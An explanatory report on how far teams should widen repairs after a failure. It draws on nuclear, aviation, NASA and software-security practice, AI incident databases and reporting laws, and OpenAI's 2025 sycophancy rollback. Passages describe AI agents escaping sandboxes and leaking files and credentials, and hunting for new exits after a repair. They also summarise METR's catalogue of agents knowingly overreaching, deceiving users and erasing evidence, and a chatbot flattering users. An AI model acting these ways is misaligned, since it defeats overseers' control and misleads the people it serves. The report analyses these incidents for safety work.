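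Suppose that $150,000 of the harm expected from the sandbox path comes from the chance that an agent will carry passwords out through it, and that the rating for the passwords includes the same $150,000. Together, the two issues then account for $250,000 of expected harm a year instead of $400,000, and the ranked list removes $660,000 instead of $810,000. Once the team has dealt with the passwords, closing the path takes two weeks and removes only another $50,000. If the team considers only average harm, the path now ranks below the slow withdrawal.

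The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous. If two faults are dangerous only in combination, a careful rater will score each near zero, and the team won't fix either. The team can catch some of these cases by asking raters to judge short scenarios as well as individual faults. For example, a scenario might describe an agent that escapes during a session too long for the monitoring software.

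One repair can also fix several problems. The team might spend three weeks building a new test environment with no outside connection, temporary passwords and complete monitoring. This would fix the sandbox path, the passwords and the monitoring gap. Leaving overlaps aside, it would remove $550,000 a year in three weeks of work, while separate repairs would take four. If the team counted only the sandbox path, the new environment would look like poor value, removing about $67,000 a year per week of work. Lunney and colleagues warn that teams miss such opportunities when they look at each incident in isolation, and recommend rereading the postmortems of similar incidents.

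In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) shows that working down a priority list generally fails to remove the most risk when the benefits of different repairs are uncertain and related to each other. He recommends comparing whole sets of repairs instead. A spreadsheet can handle the 128 sets that seven issues make, but fifty issues make more than a quadrillion. A team with that many issues would have to concentrate on those that share a machine, a password or a safeguard.

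## How aviation, nuclear power and software teams set the scope of a fix

A team with seven issues can compare every possible set of repairs, but aviation regulators, nuclear plants and large software companies have far too many known problems to do that. They use simpler rules to decide how much to fix after a failure. Most look for the same fault elsewhere, and some also look for other faults with the same cause. They use severity mainly to decide how soon to act and how thoroughly to search.

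### Nuclear power

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators wrongly concluded from their instruments that the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut off the emergency supply. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, before the core was damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it still hadn't done so by March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

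The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now expects plants to search for repeats of a serious problem, including in reports from other plants. The NRC grades problems by safety significance as green, white, yellow or red, and normally carries out an extra inspection for anything above green. For white problems, the mildest grade above green, inspectors follow the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), which took effect in July.

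Inspectors check that the plant has looked for the same fault elsewhere (an extent of condition review) and for other faults with the same root causes (an extent of cause review). The extent of cause review has to cover different departments and types of equipment. In the NRC's example, a plant had misaligned part of the system that injects cooling water in an emergency. The fire protection staff realised that their systems relied on the same method of tagging and aligning equipment, so the plant changed its procedure for controlling the fire systems and trained all the fire protection staff.

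How far an extent of cause review reaches depends on what the plant accepts as the root cause. If the plant stops at "a technician misread a tag", it will look for other misread tags, but if it goes on to "two departments share a confusing tagging method", it will find the fire systems. The NRC wants plants to keep asking why until they reach causes beyond their control. A failure to plan for lightning can be a root cause, but the strike itself can't, because the plant can't prevent the next one. A scope that is too narrow is first on the NRC's list of the most common mistakes in these analyses.

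The NRC looks more closely at more severe failures. For a white problem, inspectors challenge the plant's analysis but don't have to do their own. For worse performance, they follow the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021) and independently assess the extent of condition and extent of cause. NRC (2011) describes three levels of extra inspection, which become deeper and broader as the problem becomes more significant. The highest level can reach safety programmes that had no part in the original failure. Even at that level, inspectors don't demand repairs to everything that shares the failed item's rating.

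When a plant finds a White problem on its own, the NRC follows it up through routine inspections rather than the extra inspection. This gives staff less reason to keep quiet about a problem. The equal-severity rule would need a similar concession, because under it, recording problems honestly creates extra work.

Extent of condition reviews can become a formality. After the Columbia plant in Washington State illegally shipped radioactive waste, NRC inspectors accepted the plant's extent of condition review, and an NRC employee filed a formal dissent. In NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), the panel reviewing the dissent noted that the inspectors themselves had described other weaknesses behind the shipment, including poor procedures for cleaning up the used fuel pool, inaccurate survey records and no formal system for managing the pool's filters. Given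 these weaknesses, the panel "could not understand the rationale" for accepting the review.

Some of the best evidence that these searches work also comes from Davis-Besse. In 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to check theirs, and wanted the most vulnerable ones inspected by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse negotiated a delay of several weeks. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the reactor's pressure. The search prompted by Oconee's cracks had uncovered a far more dangerous problem, but almost too late, so a same-fault search needs a deadline as well as a scope.

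After major accidents, the NRC has gone much further. Its action plan after Three Mile Island covered operator training, control-room design, instruments and emergency planning at plants across the country. Most of this was linked to the accident, though sometimes loosely. There was too much to do at once, so the agency ranked the open items together with its other unresolved safety issues. It graded each one high, medium, low or "drop", based on how much risk a solution would remove and how much it would cost. This method is close to the ranked list that worked best for the example team.

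Fukushima led to a similar programme. In 2012, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare portable backup equipment, improve the vents on reactors similar in design to Fukushima's, and install better gauges in the pools that hold used fuel. Even a plant hundreds of miles from the sea had to be able to keep its fuel cool after losing all power, whatever caused the loss. But in 2013 the agency's commissioners turned down a staff recommendation to order filters for the vents, and they dropped the idea in 2015.

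No US power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but this is weaker evidence for the programmes than it sounds. US reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since. Sornette and his co-authors tested a cautious prediction of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years against the industry's record. At that rate, there would be a 64% chance of no accident in 4,500 reactor-years.

### Aircraft

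The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can require a repair to every aircraft of a given design by issuing an airworthiness directive. Under the regulation, eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. Anyone who operates an aircraft without complying breaks the law on every flight. The directive applies even if the owner has already modified the affected part. If the modification affects the owner's ability to do the required work, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another solution.

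Airworthiness directives give the same-fault policy legal force, and they don't require an accident or even a failure in flight. According to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the agency's Corrective Action Review Board decides whether an unsafe condition exists and needs a directive. If one 737 has a cracked bracket, the board considers the brackets on the other 737s, but doesn't add the model's other known problems that looked equally dangerous.

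The board considers severity when it decides how urgent the repair is. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes how this works at the FAA's Seattle office, which handles the Boeing aircraft in production. The board decides whether a condition is unsafe by considering its calculated risk alongside other factors, such as lessons from past accidents. It uses only two numbers to decide how soon to act: the risk to the whole fleet over the next 90 days, and how long the fleet could keep flying without a repair before the accumulated risk reached a limit.

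Each issue is therefore prioritized separately, whether or not something else has just failed. This uses severity more directly than the equal-severity rule does, but it has gaps. The National Academies found that the board relied on single estimates without properly considering their uncertainty, and that there was no documented process for outsiders to review them. They also found no guidance on when to add up the risks from several open issues on the same type of aircraft. Ten issues could each fall just below the limit but together put the aircraft well over it.

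### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down. The following week, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond.

The directive covered the right aircraft, since every MAX had the same software, but it was too narrow because it left the fault in place and relied on pilots to cope with it. The FAA already knew that the permanent solution was a design change. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a 2020 investigation by the committee's Democratic majority, the agency expected Boeing to have one ready by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

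In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without new software, MCAS could cause more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, killing over 2,900 people. If the risk is spread evenly, that is about one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. Between the two crashes, the fleet grew from around 240 aircraft to only 387, so by the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash in those four and a half months was about 1%.

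On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed and killed all 157 people on board. The estimated chance of a second crash had probably been much too low, though the crash could also have been extremely bad luck. The FAA had assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had reacted too slowly in a simulator, and the House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. If 1 pilot in 10 would have failed, the chance of a second crash in that period rises to about 11%.

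The FAA had also received signs of a wider problem. In a December presentation to the agency, Boeing acknowledged that its engineers had finished analysing possible failures before they changed MCAS during flight tests, and hadn't repeated the analysis afterwards. Boeing said this broke no rules, and the FAA agreed. An extent of cause review would have looked for other systems that Boeing had changed after analysing their safety. In February 2019, less than a month before the second crash, FAA officials told two committee leaders that the Lion Air accident was a "one-off".

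After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use two sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, repaired a warning that should have alerted pilots when the sensors disagreed, and recommended simulator training. The FAA's return-to-service directive also required airlines to separate some wiring that hadn't caused either crash but could, if it short-circuited, move the same part of the tail as MCAS. Including another fault with a similar possible effect goes beyond the same-fault policy, but it falls far short of reviewing every equally serious problem.

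### Software outages

Software companies usually decide for themselves how much to repair after an outage. At Google, every postmortem on an outage that users noticed must include at least one high-priority repair. Lunney and colleagues explain that engineers set these priorities by how likely the same incident is to happen again without the repair, and how severe it would be. A repair that would also prevent several unrelated outages doesn't get a higher priority for that. A team that followed this scale strictly would come close to the cause-only rule.

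Lunney and colleagues warn against fitting the repair too closely to one incident, and quote a colleague's remark that "we sometimes have incidents that rhyme". An alert for the exact signal that would have revealed the last outage will help only if the next one happens in the same way. They recommend monitoring what users experience, such as error rates, because this can reveal many different faults.

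Google did something similar after its automation erased disks around the world. Its published example postmortem includes a planned fix that would stop any single operation from affecting servers across certain boundaries. This would protect against the bug that caused the accident and against other faulty operations that nobody has discovered.

Some engineers think reviews pay too much attention to repairs. John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy who helped popularise blameless postmortems, has long argued that reviews should aim at learning rather than fixing. J. Paul Reed makes a similar case in *Beyond the "Fix-it" Treadmill*, an article in ACM Queue. He cites a survey in which 91% of respondents saw collecting and recording repairs as the core purpose of their reviews. He then spent three months observing twelve engineers at a company where teams usually worked out their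 own repairs before the review meeting. They used the meeting to compare how each group had thought the system worked.

In one case, a security engineer had disabled some risky options in a networking library that the whole company used. Days later, another team released a new version of its service and caused an outage. The review found that the security team did not know which versions of its library were in use. The company began tracking them, and the security team started asking groups that still used old versions why they did. The company could have missed this gap if it had limited its repairs to the outage, although a good extent-of-cause review might have found it.

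Reed also reports that teams could decide not to make a repair. A team might accept a series of small outages if it could recover quickly and had more important work to do. This directly challenges the cause-only rule, under which the failed issue always gets repaired, and fits the argument that a failure caused by bad luck shouldn't change the team's priorities. But evidence from one strong company with no comparison group can't show whether this style of review reduces outages. Small outages also do so little harm that a team can go through ten of them and learn from them, which isn't true of plane crashes.

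A company with many incidents can look for patterns across them instead of relying on one review. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that executes the models, and about 40% of those were timeouts. The classification guided repairs for whole groups of incidents, such as better isolation between endpoints and checks that long-running connections were still alive.

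Ranganathan and colleagues report that these measures reduced the impact of incidents and sped up recovery, though they call some of the evidence "directional". The groups are also less precise than they look from the percentages, because the researchers classified incidents with several contributing factors by the one that appeared first in the summary. A team using these counts to decide what to fix could easily miss a factor that often contributed but rarely came first.

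### Security flaws that come back

In software security, attackers quickly exploit the flaws that a narrow repair leaves behind. When a company releases a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and look for a similar mistake nearby or another way to reach the same flaw. Security researchers try to find these problems before attackers do through *variant analysis*, a search for other flaws like one just reported. They may look for the same mistake throughout the code, which corresponds roughly to a review of extent of condition. They may also study why their automated tests missed the mistake and improve the tests, which corresponds roughly to a review of extent of cause.

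Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown flaws, has counted how often attackers benefit from incomplete fixes. It studies *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Of the 24 zero-days that defenders caught attackers using in 2020, 6 were closely related to publicly known flaws. For some of these, attackers only had to change a line or two of an earlier attack. In 2022, 17 of 41 were variants of previously reported flaws.

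In one of the 2022 cases, Microsoft had followed the narrowest version of the cause-only rule, patching a flaw in Windows by blocking the route that an example attack used. The underlying mistake remained, and attackers reached it by another route. In another, Apple had fixed a flaw in its browser software years earlier, then accidentally reintroduced it while reorganising the code. A wider search at the time of the original fix wouldn't have prevented that, but a permanent test for the flaw might have.

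These counts make a good case for the same-fault policy. In both years, at least a quarter of the known zero-days resembled something defenders had already seen, which is a clearer warning than they get for most other unrepaired problems. But the counts include only detected attacks, and they don't measure how many attacks variant analysis has prevented. A close resemblance between two flaws also doesn't prove that a reasonable search would have found the second.

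An AI agent may adapt to a repair, as an attacker does, whereas an accidental fault in a reactor doesn't. If an agent needs internet access to finish a task, it may look for another way out of the sandbox after the team closes the path through the package service. The team in the example should therefore search for other exits, even if it leaves the chatbot alone.

### Widening a fix by severity alone

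None of these fields normally follows the equal-severity rule:

| Practice | What triggers a wider search | How far it reaches | Closest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspections | A problem graded white or worse | The same fault and other effects of its causes | Same-fault and same-cause |
| Nuclear programmes after major accidents | A meltdown | Related weaknesses at all plants, limited by risk and cost | Same-cause, with ranking |
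| Airworthiness directives | An unsafe condition, with or without an accident | Every aircraft of the same design | Same-fault |
| Software postmortems | An outage, often one that users notice | Causes of the outage, sometimes a whole class of faults | Cause-only or same-cause |
| Variant analysis | A newly reported or exploited flaw | Similar flaws and other routes to the same one | Same-fault |

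Aviation and nuclear regulators do rate the severity of unrelated problems, but they compare each one with a standing limit or rank it against the others by risk and cost. A problem over the limit needs attention even if nothing has failed. This makes the equal-severity rule less necessary, provided the limit is sensible and people enforce it. The rule matters most for an organisation that has tolerated problems it should already have fixed.

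NASA's response to the *Challenger* accident is the closest example of the equal-severity rule among these cases. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes how NASA's design centres, astronauts and other groups listed the problems they wanted the agency to address. Every item listed was in the top severity class, meaning its failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. NASA chose 90 of these items for redesign, testing or analysis before the next flight, and the number of mandatory changes later grew to 159. Most of the changes addressed concerns that people had raised before the accident, and many, including 23 to the main engines, had nothing to do with the booster seals.

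But NASA didn't repair everything in the same class as the seals. The class had 2,369 items at the time of the accident, and NASA's review raised the total to 4,686, partly because new rules counted individual components separately. In the engines' pumps and turbines, the count rose from 8 to 67. A team that had to fix every problem of equal severity could double its workload just by describing the same system in more detail.

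The class was also a poor measure of how serious a problem looked beforehand, because it ignored probability. Before *Challenger*, items in this class had failed 56 times in flight without causing the disaster that the class implied. NASA's managers had to use their own judgement to choose the 159 changes, and the formal analyses of failures and hazards had little influence. The National Research Council could trace only 1 of the 23 engine changes and 4 of the 48 orbiter changes to those analyses. NASA brought in a separate contractor to check the analysis for each major part of the shuttle, but too late to affect most of the changes.

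NASA and contractor staff told the National Research Council that the break in flights had let them address known hazards. This is a practical argument for wider repairs that doesn't depend on what the failure revealed. With the shuttles already grounded, more work on them delayed missions less than it otherwise would have. A software team that has taken a product offline for one repair may likewise be able to make others with less disruption, if those don't keep it offline much longer.

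It's hard to tell how much safer the shuttle became. NASA lost one shuttle in its first 25 missions and one in the next 110, but even if the risk had been the same throughout, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the two losses fell in the first 25. The second loss, *Columbia* in 2003, was caused by a foam strike. NASA had known about foam strikes when it drew up its list of changes, but it had grown used to them and was still treating them mainly as a maintenance problem when *Columbia* launched.

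## What AI incident databases and reporting rules record

The National Research Council could criticise NASA's choice of repairs because NASA had recorded its critical items, the problems its staff wanted addressed, and the changes it made. AI developers publish nothing comparable. Outsiders depend mainly on incident databases and on laws that require developers to report certain failures. These sources can show which weaknesses have caused harm, but applying the equal-severity rule also requires knowing about weaknesses that have not caused any.

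### How the databases gather entries

The AI Incident Database relies on the public to submit news stories and other accounts. Editors decide which ones belong, and accounts of the same event go into one entry. An event qualifies if an AI system played a part in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that the site runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. The database had listed more than 1,000 incidents by 2025.

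The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search reputable news media for reports of harm and has thousands of entries. The AIAAIC Repository, an independent collection of AI incidents and controversies, also accepts submissions from the public, but its definition covers only events that have become public.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects weaknesses instead of events, like the public lists of software flaws that security teams use. Each entry describes a way a model, dataset or system can fail, whether or not anyone has been hurt. This makes AVID the closest of the four to a register of known issues. But it contains only weaknesses that someone has chosen to make public, which would exclude most of what is in a developer's private register.

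A typical entry in the AI Incident Database gives the date, the alleged developer and deployer, the people harmed, and links to the coverage. Editors can add labels from several classification schemes. One labels technical causes as "known" or "potential", and another separates harms that have occurred from those that may yet occur. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database, so a search for every incident with a particular cause will miss some.

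### What the entries leave out

Suppose a journalist reports the leak from the example team's sandbox, and the story becomes a database entry. The entry would record the company's name, the date and the fact that an AI agent copied test files to a public website. It probably wouldn't record that the team had known about the path, had put its severity at $200,000 a year and had six other open issues. It might also omit whether the team later fixed any of those six.

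Records of near misses are scarce for a similar reason. The AI Incident Database accepts them, but someone outside the company has to find out first. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. In US aviation, pilots can report their own near misses confidentially to NASA and get some protection from penalties. Automated monitoring wouldn't fill the gap completely. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues, which found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

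Earlier warnings usually enter the record only if a journalist, a court or a regulator finds them. All three have more reason to investigate a serious failure than a minor one, so warnings will look more common before serious failures even if they weren't.

The databases and reporting rules also record no severity ratings, except for ratings of the harm that followed. They record little about repairs either. The European Commission's reporting template has a field for an incident's "end date", but Sidhu and colleagues note that this could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Neither date would show how broad the fix was.

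### Counting only the failures

Adding these fields would still leave a larger problem, which is that a database of harms has no entries for the problems that never caused any. Suppose it records 20 sandbox leaks in a year, each costing $2.8 million. That is consistent with very different levels of danger:

| | Few open paths | Many open paths |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a path like the team's | 40 | 2,000 |
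| Leaks in the database | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that a given path leaks in a year | 50% | 1% |
| Expected harm per path | $1,400,000 | $28,000 |

The $230,000 repair is well worth making in the first case and a poor use of money in the second, but the database would look identical in both.

Similarly, finding that warnings preceded most leaks doesn't show that companies should always act on such warnings. Suppose there were 2,000 open paths, and someone had recorded a warning before 16 of the 20 leaks. If 1,584 of the 1,980 paths that didn't leak had warnings too, then 16 of the 1,600 paths with a warning leaked, as did 4 of the 400 without one. Both rates are 1%, so the warnings were useless for predicting which paths would leak.

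The databases therefore can't show that other problems of the same severity are about to cause failures, which would support the equal-severity rule, or that those problems are harmless, which would support the cause-only rule. They also don't show successful repairs, because a company that fixes all seven of its issues and has no incident gets no entry, and neither does one that fixes nothing and gets lucky.

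The number of AI failures is open to dispute, as is the number of reactor failures at Fukushima. Sidhu and colleagues list several unsettled questions, such as whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many deployments. A team would have to settle these questions before using industry data to correct its own ratings.

### METR's 44 agent incidents

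METR's collection gets closer to what developers see internally. In May 2026 it published a report on the risks of AI agents inside four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It included 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where they came from:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of what the models could do. METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and chose the most interesting after a quick review.
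- 24 came from public documents, which METR had a language model search. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards and 3 were in an OpenAI blog post.
- 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously.

The collection is therefore an unbalanced sample of the four companies. Almost half of the incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, and none of the public ones come from Google or Meta. These counts are better evidence of which companies publish such incidents than of whose agents behave worst. If readers treated them as a safety ranking, companies would have a reason to publish less.

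METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It scored each incident on *overreach*, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task (such as by breaking out of a sandbox), and on *deception*, meaning what it did to avoid detection (such as erasing evidence) (*Progress Report*, 2026). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within their task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down.

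METR's scoring is a better basis for deciding what to fix than a scale based on damage, because a harmless escape can still get a high score. But the scores don't measure ex ante severity, because they leave out how likely the events were. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to place each incident within its tier, and seven of the incidents came from that model's own system card.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if companies had applied it.

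That is encouraging, but an agent that successfully hid its tracks would be much less likely to appear in the collection. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies didn't notice or report. The finding also depends on the monitoring running, so the example team has a reason to fix the software that skips very long sessions, even though that gap played no part in Friday's leak.

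### Proposals for better records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes a way to find the causes of an incident and lists the evidence investigators would need. It draws on an aviation method that traces an accident from the pilot's error back through the conditions of the flight and poor supervision to how the organisation works. For AI agents, an investigator would likewise work back from the agent's errors to the context, such as the tools it had, and to the system, such as its training data and standing instructions.

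In the sandbox leak, the agent may have mistaken a public website for part of the test. The package service gave the agent more access than it needed. The agent's training may also have rewarded finishing tasks by any available route. Each possible cause would need a different fix, and the training problem could affect every agent the company trains the same way.

To choose between such explanations, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and details of its tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that public databases usually lack this evidence, because reporting is voluntary and records such as a model's chain of thought can be sensitive. It therefore separates what an incident report should include from what developers should keep and show to investigators on request.

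This would be very useful for the same-cause policy. It would be less useful for the equal-severity rule, because the paper's main categories of cause don't include a developer's decision to leave a known weakness unfixed.

Sidhu and colleagues come closer to covering such decisions. They want developers to preserve an incident's organisational background as well as its technical logs. This background includes documented safeguards, registers of assumed risks, and the routes staff used to approve or escalate a decision. With those records, an investigator could see what else the team knew about on Friday and who agreed to leave it.

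According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for similar behaviour. The search would help investigators avoid counting only failures. A developer would learn something very different if a model tried to leave its sandbox in 3 of 10 million training attempts than if it tried in 300,000 of them.

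Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades. Drug companies in the US must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. The FDA warns that these reports can't show how common a side effect is, because many cases go unreported and the database doesn't count people who took the drug without problems. The agency uses a separate system, Sentinel, to estimate this from insurance claims and medical records. AI developers could similarly use their logs to find out how often a weakness came close to causing harm.

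Investigators could also run case-control studies, which researchers use to look for the causes of rare diseases. For each incident, they would take the developer's register from the day before and pick a few issues that had the same rating as the one that failed but didn't fail themselves. They could then check whether the failed issues had received more warnings or gone longer without a review. This would help show whether equal ratings had meant equal danger, though it wouldn't give the probability of a failure. It would require access to registers that companies keep private.

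The researchers Dixon and Frase have argued for mandatory reports of all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity. Sidhu and colleagues note that this could overwhelm the companies and authorities that have to read the reports, although harms that look trivial individually can be serious in total, as with the chatbot's weak language filter.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate incident rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most powerful general-purpose models. The provider of a high-risk system has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. These duties cover the incident and the system involved, but not unrelated problems that had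 looked just as serious beforehand.

For general-purpose models, the Act requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, they report a root cause analysis, their actual or planned response, and any related patterns they have noticed, such as data on near misses. The reports therefore also cover similar problems, but only those that seem connected to the incident. The Code deals with other serious risks through a separate duty to keep them at an acceptable level.

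California's SB 53 requires much less. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report gives the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to include the root cause or any repairs. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition and requires a similar report within 72 hours.

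The proposed FRONTIER Act would set a national rule. It is meant to override closely related state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the bills covered in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse.

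The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In California, both count only if they lead to death or injury. The example team's leak would probably not be reportable in California or New York, since nobody was hurt and the agent didn't deceive anyone. It might be reportable under the House bill, depending on how regulators interpret "loss of control".

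However, within 72 hours, a developer would only have to report the date, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. A new official in the Commerce Department could add items by regulation, so the government could ask about root causes or earlier warnings without a new law.

Another part of the bill creates the wider duty. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would report any weakness in how the company controls catastrophic risks and recommend fixes. The company would have 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier would have another 7 days to judge whether that is enough. The government could also order an extra assessment after an incident.

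These recommendations wouldn't depend on a failure or be limited to its cause, so they are more like aviation's standing limits than like the equal-severity rule. They would cover only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event, which would leave out most of the example register. The standard is also fairly loose. Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a very useful model could keep some serious weaknesses.

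The verifiers could still produce the dated lists that outsiders now lack. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved fell short of the standard, but it could defend itself by showing that it had identified the weakness, recommended an adequate repair and been ignored. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to record every serious weakness before anything went wrong, though also a reason to pad the list with minor ones. Companies would have to publish the reports but could remove details that might compromise their security.

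Staff are often the only people who know about an ignored warning. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, and therefore employees, report incidents confidentially. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the act, unlike an earlier proposal, does not protect whistleblowers.

Another bill introduced in 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover more near misses. PYMNTS reports that companies would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight.

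| Rule | Root cause | Corrective action | Similar or equally serious risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Investigation required | Required for the system involved | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Analysis required | Company describes its response | Related patterns, including near misses |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | Not required |
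| Proposed FRONTIER Act | Not required in the report, but regulators could add it | Outside verifiers recommend it at the largest companies | Any weakness in controlling catastrophic risk |

Under the American rules, the one way a developer can commit itself to more is through its safety framework. California and New York require large developers to publish a framework describing how they respond to critical incidents, and to follow it. If a company promised in its framework to review every known issue that had looked as serious as the one that caused the failure, breaking that promise could be a violation. The company could later remove the promise, but in California it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

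## Chatbot failures at OpenAI and xAI in 2025

In May 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI went beyond fixing that one problem and widened the range of problems that could stop a launch. It made this commitment in a blog post rather than a safety framework. The same month, Elon Musk's company xAI announced repairs to its chatbot Grok, which had been inserting claims about "white genocide" into unrelated conversations. Less than two months after that announcement, Grok was praising Hitler.

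### Why OpenAI released the update

The ChatGPT failure was a case of *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The agreeable chatbot on the example team's register has the same weakness. OpenAI finished releasing its update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the failure.

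OpenAI published a fuller postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

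Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically warned of sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, also has a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI therefore knew about the issue, but it hasn't published a rating of how serious the risk looked before the launch.

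OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' unease, but decided to trust the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". Outcome bias may have influenced that judgement. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and if testers had felt uneasy about those too, ignoring them again could have been reasonable. The missing test is a better reason to criticise OpenAI, because the company could have noticed it was missing without knowing how the launch would turn out.

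By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's message, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The restoration took about 24 hours, the same time the example team needs to withdraw a release.

### A wider list of reasons to stop a launch

Some of OpenAI's planned changes dealt only with sycophancy. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and set out to revise its training and its use of feedback. Other changes could catch different problems. OpenAI planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.

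OpenAI's broadest change was to treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It already had some tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them mainly to track progress. It now promised to block launches over such problems even when the evidence was imprecise and user trials had gone well.

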